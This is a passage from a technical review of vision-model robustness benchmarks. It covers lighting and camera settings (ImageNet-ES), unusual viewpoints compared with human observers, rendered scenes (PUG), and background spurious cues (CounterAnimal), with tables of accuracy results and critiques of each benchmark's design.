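The ordering of the factors is therefore weak evidence. The large effect of occlusion is the safest result, because occlusion is the only factor that changes nothing outside the area under the pasted pieces.

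### From ten classes to models trained on the web

Zhao and colleagues describe the lack of robustness as a general problem of current vision models. But their networks were small and learned the ten classes from 8,532 pictures that deliberately excluded the test poses and shapes. The result is little evidence about a model trained on hundreds of millions of photographs, many of which presumably show cars in fog and chairs at odd angles.

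Even among networks trained on the ten classes, the drop in score varies widely. The ResNet-50 in *NOVUM* averages 51.4% over the five factors of OOD-CV, about 48 points below its score on ordinary PASCAL3D+ pictures. The ResNet-50 in *OOD-CV-v2* drops by 14 points, though the test pictures also differ. In *NOVUM*, a ViT-B/16 averages 59.0%, and the paper's own model, which represents each class as a three-dimensional volume, averages 85.2%.

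Nobody seems to have published CLIP's accuracy on OOD-CV as a plain classification test, although question-answering versions of the benchmark exist. The claim that current models fail on unusual poses, contexts and weather is therefore untested on OOD-CV for the leading encoders. The evidence about these encoders comes from two other designs. In one, researchers photograph the same picture repeatedly, and in the other, annotators mark unusual factors in existing photographs.

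### The same picture under different light

Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, introduced ImageNet-ES, where ES stands for environment and sensor. They displayed 2,000 photographs from Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, on a large screen in a dark room, and photographed the screen with a real camera. Between shots they changed only the room light, by turning two ceiling lamps on or off, and three camera settings:

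- ISO, the sensor's sensitivity, which brightens a picture but adds noise
- shutter speed, which sets how long light reaches the sensor
- aperture, the size of the lens opening, which also affects how much of the scene is in focus

The test half has 1,000 pictures. For each picture and each light, the camera took 27 shots with fixed combinations of settings and five on automatic exposure. The whole dataset has 202,000 images. The object, pose, background and label are the same in every shot of a picture, so a difference in accuracy between two of those shots can come only from the light and the camera.

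The successor, ImageNet-ES Diverse (Baek, Han and colleagues, 2025, *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*), replaces the glowing screen with printed pictures, which only reflect light, and uses six lighting conditions. The table gives accuracy in per cent on both sets. "Best setting" is the one fixed combination on which the model is most accurate, chosen using the correct labels. "Most confident shot" uses no labels and selects, from all 27 fixed shots of a picture, the one on which the model's confidence is highest.

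| Model | Original pictures | ES, automatic exposure | ES, best setting | Diverse, automatic exposure | Diverse, most confident shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3 | 32.2 | 80.1 | 17.6 | 43.3 |
| SwinV2-B | 92.0 | 60.1 | 89.0 | 30.8 | 55.3 |
| OpenCLIP-b | 94.3 | 66.3 | 92.7 | 38.8 | 67.6 |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.7 | 79.1 | 94.7 | 45.5 | 74.4 |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7 | 84.3 | 94.2 | 62.8 | 82.9 |

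The best-setting column serves as a control. OpenCLIP-h scores the same on well-exposed photographs of the screen as on the originals, so photographing a screen does not in itself lower the score. The 15.6 points it loses with automatic exposure must come from the exposure.

Foundation vision models do better than ResNet-50 here, but they still lose much of their accuracy. Im, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in *Measurement Plasticity* that plain zero-shot CLIP ViT-B/16 falls from 87.6% on the originals to 49.0% on ImageNet-ES and 37.7% on ImageNet-ES Diverse with automatic exposure. When they let CLIP vote over several shots, chosen because their internal features resembled those of ordinary ImageNet pictures, accuracy rose to 87.9% on ImageNet-ES but only 67.3% on ImageNet-ES Diverse. With the right exposures, CLIP can therefore recognise objects on the screen about as well as in the originals,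 but on the prints it remains about 20 points worse.

Some of that remainder may be unrecoverable, because a badly exposed photograph can contain too little information for anyone to identify the object. For ResNet-50 with the lamps on, accuracy averages 79.0% over the five best fixed camera settings and 4.5% over the five worst. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that some shots lose the features that identify the object, so the highest achievable score is unknown. They compare models with human vision only through example pictures, in which models sometimes do best on shots that people find too bright or too dark. They don't measure how far models fall short of people.

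The design also separates the effect of lighting from that of the camera settings. Switching the lamps changed accuracy by up to 18.2 points when the settings were fixed and by 2.4 to 4.4 points with automatic exposure.

Digitally altered images are a poor substitute for real bad photographs in training. When Baek and colleagues added DeepAugment and AugMix to the fine-tuning of a ResNet-50, its accuracy rose from 51.7% to 57.4% on ImageNet-C but fell from 50.4% to 49.1% on ImageNet-ES. In a separate run without digital colour changes, replacing half of the fine-tuning images with real photographs from the studio raised accuracy on ImageNet-ES from 49.6% to 55.8%.

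### Factors marked on existing photographs

*ImageNet-X* (2022) labels what is unusual about existing ImageNet photographs, covering all 50,000 test photographs and 12,000 training photographs. Annotators saw each photograph beside the three from its class that a ResNet-50 classified correctly with the highest confidence, which served as typical examples. They could choose several of sixteen factors, including pose, background, lighting, size, texture and various kinds of occlusion. They marked "subcategory" when the object was a distinct type or breed within its class.

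This design covers all 1,000 classes, so any ImageNet classifier can be scored on it at no extra cost. But it holds nothing still. A photograph marked for its pose may also have an odd background, and no ordinary version of it exists for comparison. The designs differ mainly in what stays the same between an ordinary picture and an unusual one:

| Design | What stays the same | Rival explanations for a loss |
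|---|---|---|
| OOD-CV, photographs from the web | The other factors, as far as annotators could see | Picture quality, class mix, an unnoticed second factor |
| OOD-CV, pasted occluders | Everything that the pasted pieces don't cover | Artificial edges, class mix |
| ImageNet-ES | The whole picture and its label | Shots that nobody could read |
| ImageNet-X | Nothing | Any factor that tends to occur with the marked one, wrong labels |

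Wrong labels are a particular risk for ImageNet-X. The sidewinder that ImageNet labels as a horned viper would probably look to an annotator like an unusual type of horned viper. A model that correctly answers "sidewinder" would then seem to have trouble with subcategories.

Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, used the annotations to compare 84 zero-shot CLIP models with 127 models trained on images alone, most of them with ImageNet labels. They measured effective robustness one factor at a time, with all the photographs as the reference test and those marked for that factor as the harder test. Measuring them separately doesn't remove the overlap between factors.

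The CLIP models were more robust than the others on six of ten factors: subcategory, colour, shape, texture, and objects that are smaller or larger than usual. They followed the same trend on background, and were less robust on pose and when only part of the object was visible. So the trouble OOD-CV's small networks have with pose and missing parts seems the most likely to carry over to CLIP, and their trouble with texture and shape seems less likely to. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024) also finds that CLIP and SigLIP lose accuracy at unusual viewpoints.

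Researchers can also isolate factors statistically, using photographs whose faults have been marked. *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users* (2023) estimates how much each marked fault changes CLIP's zero-shot accuracy. Across ten ViT-B/32 models with different training data, rotation lowered accuracy by 5 to 16 points and blur by 3 to 14. A framing fault was associated with accuracy 4 to 11 points higher, probably because badly framed photographs have something else in common that helps CLIP, such as a closer view of the object. A statistical model can hold constant only what annotators have marked.

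The wide ranges across models of the same size suggest that a model's weakness to one factor depends heavily on its training data. Tu and colleagues found the same with CLIP models. Those trained on LAION, a public collection of web images with captions, were more robust to unusual shapes but less robust to unusual poses and backgrounds than those trained on OpenAI's 400 million image-caption pairs. Models trained on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion LAION pairs followed a single trend, so the source of the images mattered more than their number.

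## Unusual viewpoints and the comparison with people

Researchers have compared models with people at recognizing objects from unusual angles. ImageNet-D, ImageNet-Hard and ImageNet-ES were released without human scores, so they don't show how far models fall short of people.

Unlike most other nuisance factors, viewpoint changes an object's whole outline. A bus seen from above has a different outline from a bus seen from the side, whereas fog and blur leave shapes roughly in place. A program can add fog to millions of training photographs, but it can't easily turn a photographed bus around, because the photograph doesn't show the other sides. Web photographs also cover viewpoints unevenly. In *Not all Views are Created Equal*, a multimodal language model with a CLIP encoder mistook a mattress seen from the front for a computer. The paper attributes the error to training data that has far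 more closed laptops than mattresses from that angle.

Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, tested 38 networks on 27,540 images rendered from 3D models of 17 objects, such as a forklift and a park bench, each turned about one axis at a time. Compared with the same objects within 10° of upright, the networks lost between 14.5 and 45.5 points, and 29.5 on average. They did worst on objects turned by 90° out of the plane of the picture. Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, which was trained on 300 million extra images and on rotated copies of its training pictures, lost the least. The rotated copies made it very robust when the whole picture was rotated, but less so when only the object was.

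Networks lost less accuracy on real photographs. Abbas and Deny also tested them on CO3D, a collection of videos that crowd workers took while walking around everyday objects. Accuracy was on average only 5.2 points lower than on ImageNetV2, and four networks, including two CLIP models, lost almost nothing. The workers probably didn't film the strangest angles. Pose was also the least harmful factor in OOD-CV, which took its unusual poses from photographs.

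### The unusual-poses study

Abbas and Deny judged by eye that people would avoid many of the networks' mistakes. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, tested this directly. They built the images as follows:

1. Take 3D models of 51 objects from 51 ImageNet classes, each with a clear upright pose that EfficientNet-L2 recognises.
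2. Render each object in 180 random orientations, with no background, and run EfficientNet-L2 on the results.
3. For each object, keep the upright picture, one rotated picture that the network labelled correctly and one that it got wrong. It made no mistakes on six of the objects, so the set has 51 + 51 + 45 = 147 images.
4. Pair the correct label with one distractor. Where the network erred, the distractor is its wrong answer. Elsewhere it is normally the network's second choice.

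The 24 human observers were Finnish students. In each trial, they saw an image for 40 ms (12 observers) or 150 ms (the other 12), then half a second of flickering coloured noise, and then the two labels to choose from. Each observer saw each object in only one pose. Afterwards they went through the same images again with no time limit, and took 2 seconds per image on average.

The models had the same choice between two classes. For five vision networks trained on the ImageNet classes (SWAG, BEiT, ConvNeXt, Swin and ViT), the answer was the class with the higher output. For SigLIP, it was the label whose text matched the image better. The multimodal language models answered a written question. EfficientNet-L2 was not included. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and random guessing would score 50%.

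| Observer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Five vision networks (average) | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| SigLIP | 98.0 | 84.0 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| GPT-4 (vision preview) | 100 | 79.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2 | 45.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0 | 96.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |

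A score of 67.1% is poor with only two options, because a network that recognised a third of the rotated objects and guessed on the rest would get about the same. The use of rendered images doesn't explain the low score, since the five networks scored between 91.1% and 100% on renderings within 10° of upright.

The vision networks scored more than 30 points below people who had time to look, and about level with people who had only 40 ms. Gemini 1.5 Flash did not clearly fall short. With only 96 rotated images, each is worth about a point, so a difference of 1.2 points means little.

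### Error consistency

Two observers can have the same accuracy and still fail on different images. Error consistency measures how far two observers err on the same images beyond what their accuracies predict by chance. It applies a statistic called Cohen's kappa to whether each answer was right or wrong:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of images on which both observers are right or both are wrong, and c_exp is the share that chance would produce. If the observers have accuracies p and q, then

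c_exp = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Two observers who are each right on 70% of images would agree on 0.49 + 0.09 = 58% of them by chance. If they agree on 79%, κ is (0.79 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.5. A κ of 0 means that their errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they err on exactly the same images. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) interpret κ for observers of equal accuracy as the probability that one copies the other's response instead of answering independently.

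The measure is uninformative when accuracies differ a lot. Someone who is right 99% of the time has almost no errors to share, so their κ with a network at 67% can't exceed about 0.04. The useful comparison is between the networks and the people who had 40 ms, because their accuracies nearly match.

Ollikka and colleagues found that the networks' errors were significantly more consistent with each other than with those of the people tested. The other five networks averaged 80.0% accuracy on the pictures that EfficientNet-L2 had labelled correctly and 54.2% on those it got wrong, while people did about equally well on both sets. The networks therefore largely make the same mistakes on rotated objects, and people don't share them.

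Two examples suggest why people and networks make different mistakes. All the networks labelled a rotated stretcher "matchstick", perhaps because its legs look like matches, while most people got it right from the overall shape. Most people who saw a jellyfish from an odd angle for 40 ms took it for a lampshade, but the networks recognised it, possibly from the fine pattern on its body. Ollikka and colleagues conclude that people who see an image only briefly rely on structure and networks rely on detail, but note that a proper test would have to vary texture and structure separately.

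The size of the difference in κ is uncertain. Klein and colleagues simulated pairs of observers and found that, even with 400 images, the 95% interval for κ spans about 0.2. They recommend at least 1,000 images. Ollikka and colleagues used 96 rotated images and reported no intervals. Their choice of images also raises the networks' agreement a little. Two networks that score 80.0% on one half of the images and 54.2% on the other, and err independently within each half, would still have a κ of about 0.08. The direction of the result is more secure, because Klein and colleagues confirmed on a larger set of distorted photographs that people agree with each other more than with models. Many of the differences between individual models on that set were not statistically significant.

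### How far the choice of images matters

Ollikka and colleagues raise two caveats. The first is that nearly half of the rotated images are ones that EfficientNet-L2 got wrong, which puts similar networks at a disadvantage. They answer it by looking only at the other half, where people were almost perfect and SWAG, the best of the five networks, got 82%. This is a strong reply because a network had already labelled those images correctly, so if anything they favour networks, and SWAG still fell nearly 20 points short of people.

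The mixture exaggerates how often networks fail on a randomly turned object. Ollikka and colleagues report that EfficientNet-L2 fails on 14.5% of random poses, but its failures make up 47% of the rotated images. Weighting the two halves by the real proportions would raise the five networks' average from 67% to about 76%.

The second caveat is that the objects are synthetic and have no background. Ollikka and colleagues used such images so that only rotation could explain a difference between the upright and rotated scores. The missing background probably didn't lower the strongest networks' scores much, since Abbas and Deny found that the best networks they tested recognised rotated objects better without natural backgrounds.

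### Why Gemini might have matched people

The paper offers two explanations for Gemini's result. One is that a multimodal language model can compare the labels with the image. Someone who doesn't recognise a stretcher at first may see it once they know the options are "stretcher" and "matchstick", and Gemini may do something similar. An ordinary classifier scores its 1,000 classes before the choice is narrowed to two. The other explanation is that Gemini's training data may have contained more images or more rotated objects. It may also have included the test objects, since their 3D models were available online.

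Comparing the labels can't be enough on its own, because the two Claude models were also given the labels and did no better than the vision networks. It doesn't seem necessary for a fairly good score either. SigLIP scored about the same as GPT-4o, even though it encodes the image and the labels separately and so can't process the image again in light of the labels. Training data therefore looks like the better explanation for most of the differences between models. But Google has published too little about Gemini to settle the question, and no one has run a controlled test of either explanation.

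Changing the wording of the prompt also affected accuracy. On the pictures that EfficientNet-L2 got wrong, Gemini's accuracy fell from 95% to 91%, while GPT-4o's rose from 76% to 78%.

### Why people need time

People's accuracy on rotated objects rose from 69.8% at 40 ms to 88.4% at 150 ms, while their accuracy on upright objects was already 90.2% at 40 ms. Jolicoeur found in 1985 that people take longer to name a sketch the further it is turned from upright.

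Ollikka and colleagues list three possible reasons for the extra time:

- The brain may need to gather more evidence, because coarse and fine details reach the visual areas at different times and each signal is noisy.
- Signals may have to travel back from later visual areas to earlier ones. Visual processing seems to run mainly in one direction for about the first 80 ms, and a noise pattern straight after the image disrupts the return traffic.
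- The visual system may exchange signals with other regions, for example to direct the eyes to one part of the object after another.

The third probably starts only after about 150 ms, so it can't explain the improvement between 40 and 150 ms. The five vision networks have no equivalent of these, since they process every image in a single fixed-length pass.

The final increase, from 88.4% to 98.9%, is harder to attribute to time alone, because the untimed trials also showed the labels from the start and had no noise, and the observers had already glimpsed the same pictures. Ollikka and colleagues expect that the earlier glimpse made a negligible difference.

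### The worst viewpoint and the unusual one

An unusual viewpoint is one that photographers seldom choose. A worst viewpoint is the one on which a particular model does worst, and somebody has to search for it. Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *ViewFool*, automated the search:

1. Take 100 pictures of an object and use them to train a neural radiance field, a network that can then draw the object from any angle.
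2. Describe each viewpoint v by six numbers, three for the camera's rotation and three for its position. Limit their range so that people should still recognise the object.
3. Draw 50 viewpoints from a probability distribution p(v), render them and measure how badly the classifier does.
4. Shift the distribution towards the viewpoints that hurt the classifier most, and repeat 100 times.

The search maximises

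E[L(f(R(v)), y)] + λ · H(p)

where R(v) is the rendered picture, f the classifier, y the correct label and L the classifier's loss. E is the average over viewpoints drawn from p. H(p), the entropy of the distribution, rewards spread, and λ sets how much it counts. Without this term, the distribution would shrink towards a single point, which a photographer could never hit exactly.

Dong and colleagues ran the search on 3D models of 100 objects. The table gives the percentage of pictures that each classifier got wrong.

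| Viewpoints | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.3 | 20.7 |
| Random, within the permitted range | 54.0 | 47.5 |
| Drawn from the distribution that the search found | 88.8 | 82.1 |
| Centre of that distribution | 98 | 92 |

The second row shows how often a classifier fails on unusual viewpoints, and the last two show how easily a search can find viewpoints that make it fail. A worst-case result matters if an opponent can choose the camera angle or if a single failure would be disastrous, but it is a poor estimate of average performance.

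The failures carry over to real objects. Dong and colleagues ran the search on eight objects they had photographed with a phone, then filmed each one from near the worst viewpoint found. ResNet-50 misclassified at least 81% of the video frames for seven of the eight. It never failed on the orange, which presumably looks much the same from every side.

ImageNet-V, the resulting benchmark, has 10,000 renderings, showing each of the 100 objects from 100 viewpoints on a white background. Most of the 40 classifiers that Dong and colleagues tested get 70–80% accuracy from ordinary viewpoints, but the best accuracy on ImageNet-V was 49.85%, from a large vision transformer pretrained to fill in missing parts of images. The data augmentation methods AugMix and DeepAugment didn't help much.

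The search looked for viewpoints where ResNet-50, the surrogate model, failed. As with ImageNet-D, the results therefore reflect both a real weakness and the effect of selection, but for ImageNet-V the row for random viewpoints gives a baseline. Dong and colleagues did not include CLIP among the 40 classifiers or collect human scores. They base their claim that people can recognise the images on examples.

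The same group's next paper, *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023), replaced ImageNet-V with ImageNet-V+, which has nearly 100,000 images. ViewFool fits one bell-shaped cluster of bad viewpoints to each object. The paper argues that this misses other clusters, so its new method searches for several. Training on the viewpoints it finds made both convolutional networks and transformers more robust.

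### Views that hide the object

A search for the viewpoint where a model does worst can end on one from which nobody could name the object, such as a painting seen exactly edge-on, which looks like a line. Vision researchers call this an accidental viewpoint, meaning the camera happens to line up with the object in a way that hides its 3D shape. Errors on such views reveal little about a model, unlike errors on clear but rarely photographed views, which show a real weakness.

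*Not all Views are Created Equal* separates the two in nine models, including CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2. It uses renderings of 8,200 household products and frames from CO3D. A viewpoint is unstable for a model if a small camera movement changes the model's output vector a lot:

ins(v) = average of d(f(v), f(u)) over all viewpoints u near v

Here f(v) is the model's vector for the picture from v, and d is the cosine distance between two vectors. The paper classifies about 3% of viewpoints, the least stable ones, as unstable and sorts them by similarity into two groups. One group consists mostly of accidental views, and the paper calls the other out-of-distribution.

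CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on CO3D was 78.6% from stable viewpoints, 68.5% from out-of-distribution viewpoints and 48.4% from accidental ones. For the household products, where categories overlap, an answer counts as correct if the right label is among CLIP's top five. Top-five accuracy was 68.7%, 42.6% and 3.0%, in the same order.

The nine models largely agreed on which views were accidental but not on which were out-of-distribution. The paper measures agreement between two models as the number of views both put in a group divided by the number that either puts there. Agreement averaged 0.52 for accidental views and 0.12 for out-of-distribution views. This fits the idea that an accidental view depends on the object's geometry, which is the same for every model, while an unfamiliar view depends on what a particular model has seen. Different foundation vision models therefore probably fail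 on different viewpoints, and a benchmark of viewpoints that one model fails on may be easy for another.

The sorting is imperfect: a human annotator's judgments of which views were accidental matched the models' groups 78.3% of the time on average. Some of the loss in accuracy also comes from selection, because views are classed as unstable based on the models' own outputs.

### Rendered objects in scenes

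ImageNet-V and the unusual-poses study show objects against blank backgrounds. *PUG* (2023) places objects in realistic scenes using the Unreal Engine, a 3D game engine. Its ImageNet test has 88,328 images of 724 objects from 151 ImageNet classes, and each image varies one factor while keeping the others fixed. Because a renderer places exactly the object the researcher picked, it avoids the mismatches between prompt and picture that occur in diffusion-generated tests.

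The table gives top-1 accuracy in per cent, averaged over all settings of the factor that varies.

| What varies | ResNet-50 | Swin | DINOv2 | CLIP ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 81.5 | 83.6 | 84.5 | 72.8 |
| Object turned about its vertical axis | 38.0 | 56.9 | 47.5 | 51.8 |
| Object pitched | 23.6 | 35.3 | 28.8 | 29.0 |
| Object rolled | 22.9 | 34.2 | 28.5 | 26.4 |
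| Camera turned | 38.1 | 56.0 | 45.6 | 52.3 |
| Camera pitched | 33.1 | 45.6 | 41.1 | 39.8 |
| Camera rolled | 26.9 | 41.8 | 37.4 | 35.7 |
| Size | 35.7 | 52.9 | 43.1 | 50.6 |
| Texture | 27.0 | 40.1 | 35.0 | 41.1 |
| Background | 29.5 | 42.0 | 30.9 | 33.0 |
| Light | 13.6 | 19.1 | 6.1 | 4.3 |

The table has no row for a plain rendering with every factor at its default, so it doesn't show how much each factor lowers the score. It does show that pitching or rolling an object gives scores 14 to 25 points lower than turning it on the spot. This is to be expected of models trained on photographs, because people photograph chairs and cars from different sides much more often than tipped over. The light scores are so low that some settings may leave too little of the object visible.

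The master's thesis *Evaluating the Robustness of Vision Foundation Models on an ImageNet Class-Subset* (Leinberger, 2026) used the same engine with newer models and added the missing default setting. Each setting has 160 images. DINOv2-L and DINOv3-L classify a picture by finding the most similar ImageNet training images, and ResNet-50 uses its ordinary output layer. Accuracy is in per cent.

| Camera position | DINOv2-L | DINOv3-L | ResNet-50 |
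|---|---|---|---|
| Front (default) | 43.8 | 44.4 | 18.6 |
| Back | 28.1 | 31.3 | 11.3 |
| From above | 18.1 | 21.9 | 1.9 |

Camera position mattered more than any other factor. For DINOv2-L, the best and worst camera positions were 25.6 points apart, compared with 21.3 for the object's material, 7.5 for the background, 4.4 for lighting and 1.9 for fog. With 160 images per setting, the lighting and fog differences could easily be noise.

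DINOv2-L got fewer than half of the pictures right even from the front, so viewpoint explains only some of its errors. Some of the others come from fine distinctions between ImageNet classes. When Leinberger accepted any class in the right broad category, DINOv2-L's score rose to 59.7% for front views but only to 25.5% for views from above. Neither test has human scores, and some objects may be hard for anyone to name from directly overhead.

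Leinberger also ran newer models on PUG's ImageNet test, and the best, DINOv3-L, reached 56.6%. Strong models still have plenty of room to improve on this test, but how well people would do on it is unknown.

### Tests of rotation itself

*Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) measures how well a model's features identify the regions of a scene from new viewpoints, without asking the model to name the object. DINOv3, DINOv2, DINO and CLIP did best across all levels of difficulty, while SigLIP 2 got much worse at extreme viewpoints. The ranking varied by object, and DINOv3, which led overall, was among the worst on coat racks and guitar stands at the most extreme angles.

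*RotBench* (2025) tests whether multimodal language models can tell if a photograph has been rotated by 0°, 90°, 180° or 270°. The models struggle, even though the images were checked to make sure people could tell. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) has 2,109 questions about how far an object has turned about its vertical axis between two pictures, covering 73 products.

A vision system can score poorly on these two tests and still recognize objects well. If its output stayed exactly the same however an object was turned, it would be ideal for naming objects but couldn't tell how far the object had turned.

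## Whether a failure is really caused by the background

A model relies on the background if its answer depends on what surrounds an object and not only on the object. The background is then a *spurious cue*, something that often appears with a label in the training data without determining it, as snow does with polar bears. To show that an error comes from the background, a researcher needs to keep the object the same, change the background and find that the model's answer changes. The error may occur because the new background suggests a wrong class or because the old one supplied a clue that the model needed.

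Ordinary photographs can't provide this evidence. A photograph of a polar bear on snow and one of a polar bear on grass usually show different bears in different poses. Let A(animals, background) be a model's accuracy on a group of animals against a type of background. The gap between photographs with common backgrounds and photographs with uncommon ones is then the sum of two parts:

- background effect = A(animals from the common photographs, common background) − A(the same animals, uncommon background)
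- animal effect = A(animals from the common photographs, uncommon background) − A(animals from the uncommon photographs, uncommon background)

Photographs can be used to measure only the first and last of these accuracies, so they give the sum but not its parts. The OOD-CV images with unusual contexts have the same limitation.

### CounterAnimal

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, argue that the older hard tests, such as ImageNet-A, target the habits of ImageNet-trained networks. CLIP learned from different pictures, so a high score there may show only that it lacks ImageNet's habits, and it could still have habits of its own. To find those, they let a CLIP model choose the test:

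1. Download the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each animal class from iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife sightings. The class names come from ImageNet.
2. Delete by hand any photograph that has a wrong label, is damaged, shows several kinds of object, or shows an animal that is hidden or too small.
3. Give each photograph one of 14 background labels, such as water, snow or road.
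4. Run a CLIP ViT-B/32, trained on 400 million LAION pairs, with all 1,000 ImageNet classes as options.
5. Keep the classes whose accuracy varies by more than five points between backgrounds. For each, keep the background with the highest accuracy as the common one and the background with the lowest as the uncommon one.

CounterAnimal has 45 classes, with 7,174 photographs in the common group and 5,926 in the uncommon group. Wang and colleagues also call the groups "easy" and "hard", which fits the procedure better because the split was based on accuracy. They later checked whether the easy backgrounds were really common by counting backgrounds among the 100 LAION-5B pictures that best matched each class name. The easy background was more frequent in 36 of the 44 classes they list, although many of the counts are below ten.

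The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over classes. The last column comes from a second version of the dataset, with backgrounds selected using ResNet-50 instead of CLIP.

| Model | Common | Uncommon | Drop (points) | Drop when ResNet-50 chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-400M (the surrogate) | 67.1 | 37.0 | 30.2 | 19.7 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 69.1 | 45.6 | 23.5 | 19.8 |
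| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 85.4 | 70.3 | 15.1 | 14.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, DataComp | 89.3 | 79.9 | 9.4 | 11.8 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 81.4 | 66.1 | 15.4 | 27.7 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 85.0 | 75.0 | 10.0 | 18.4 |
| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet | 89.1 | 81.5 | 7.7 | 12.7 |

Every CLIP model loses accuracy, so the surrogate's weaknesses are not unique to it. But its own drop is inflated. It fell from 30.2 to 23.5 points when Wang and colleagues replaced their single prompt with an average of 80. Larger CLIP models and those trained on carefully filtered data lose less accuracy, but adding more unfiltered data doesn't reliably help.

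ImageNet-trained networks lose less accuracy than CLIP models that do equally well on the common photographs. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 and the ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 both score about 85% on those photographs, but the CLIP model loses five percentage points more. This reverses when the backgrounds are selected using ResNet-50, whose worst background differed from CLIP's in seven of the nine classes for which Wang and colleagues list both. They conclude that the two kinds of model have learned different spurious cues. That is plausible, since ImageNet networks that weren't used in the selection also lost more on the ResNet-50 version. But because the result depends on which model is used to select the backgrounds, CounterAnimal can't show which kind of model relies more on backgrounds overall.

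### Why CLIP's training might not remove the habit

Wang and colleagues also give a theoretical argument. In their simplified model, a picture and its caption both come from two numbers, one for the animal and one for the background. For a label y of 1 or −1,

z(animal) ~ N(y, σ²) and z ~ N(μa, s²)

where a, the type of background, equals y with probability p. Suppose that p is close to 1 and that the background signal is strong, with μ at least (σ² + 2)/2. Then a CLIP model with linear encoders gets pictures with the wrong background (a ≠ y) wrong at a rate of at least about 1 − Φ(κ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and

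κ = (σ² + 2 − 2μp) / √((1 + σ²)²σ² + (2μp − 1)²s²)

For σ = 1, s = 0.5, μ = 2 and p = 0.95, κ is −0.33 and the error rate is at least 63%, which is worse than random guessing. The same model correctly classifies at least 97% of pictures with the usual background.

The theorem covers only a toy model, but an experiment supports the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues made pictures of nine kinds of object on coloured backgrounds, with each class tied to one colour in 80% of the training pictures. Fine-tuning CLIP with its own objective made it no more robust than fine-tuning it as an ordinary classifier. So matching pictures to captions gives no protection by itself when captions and backgrounds are correlated. The theorem doesn't address how strongly they are correlated on the web.

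### Removing the background

The CounterAnimal groups differ in more than their backgrounds. The common background for vultures is sky and the uncommon one is a tree, so one group presumably shows spread wings and the other folded ones. For arctic foxes and ptarmigans, the common background is snow and the uncommon one is grass, and both animals are white in winter and mostly brown in summer. The surrogate's accuracy on arctic foxes falls from 67% on snow to 26% on grass, and some of that drop may be due to the change in the fox's coat.

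Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, tried to measure the animal effect by deleting the backgrounds:

1. Run HQES, a segmentation model that outlines every object in a picture.
2. For each outline, paint everything outside it grey, crop the picture to a square around the object and resize it.
3. Let CLIP classify each of these versions, and keep the one to which it gives the highest probability for the correct label.

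If backgrounds caused the whole gap between the common and uncommon photographs, controlling for them should eliminate it. For OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14, the gap fell from 15.0 to 8.5 points. On this estimate, backgrounds account for 6.5 points, a little over 40% of the gap, and the animals account for the other 8.5.

Step 3 uses the correct label to choose the outline, but this made little difference. When an ensemble of CLIP models chose the outline without the label, the gap was 8.8 points. Cropping is a bigger concern because it enlarges the animal, so part of the 6.5 points may come from size and not from the background. An imprecise outline can also make the background's effect look smaller by letting some background through, but the gap fell only to 12.7 points with outlines from a weaker segmentation method.

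Rubinstein and colleagues also tested AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that takes the outline as an extra input. Its gap fell only from 17.0 to 15.2 points. This small drop is much weaker evidence against a background effect, because the background stays in the picture and the outline only directs AlphaCLIP's attention.

Rubinstein and colleagues then tested all the CLIP models from the original CounterAnimal study on images with grey backgrounds. Every model still had a gap of more than 5 points between the common and uncommon photographs. The gaps hardly changed for the DataComp ViT-L/14 and a ViT-H/14 trained on another filtered dataset, staying at about 10 and 6 points. For these strong models, the uncommon photographs seem to be harder for reasons other than the background. They estimate the difference in difficulty at about 8 to 10 points. If that is right, the ImageNet-trained networks'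 drops of 8 to 15 points may have little to do with backgrounds either, but the grey-background results cover only CLIP models.

The same masking raised CLIP ViT-L/14's score from 17.6% to 60.4% on ImageNet-D's background pictures, even without using the correct label. But that model was one of ImageNet-D's surrogates, so almost any change to the pictures could have raised its score, as with ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A.

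### Tracing errors to regions of the picture

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, examined which parts of unaltered photographs CLIP used. Their method groups the patches of a picture into clusters, such as water or feathers, and blocks the model's attention to one cluster at a time. The more this lowers the match between the picture and the predicted class name, the more important the cluster is. They counted an error as background-driven if the important regions lay mostly outside an outline of the animal.

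CLIP ViT-B/16 got 32.1% of the common photographs and 46.6% of the uncommon ones wrong. Background-driven errors were 6.23% of the mistakes in the common group and 7.26% in the uncommon group, or about 2.0% and 3.4% of the photographs in each group. They therefore account for only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap in error rate. Most of the mistakes were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

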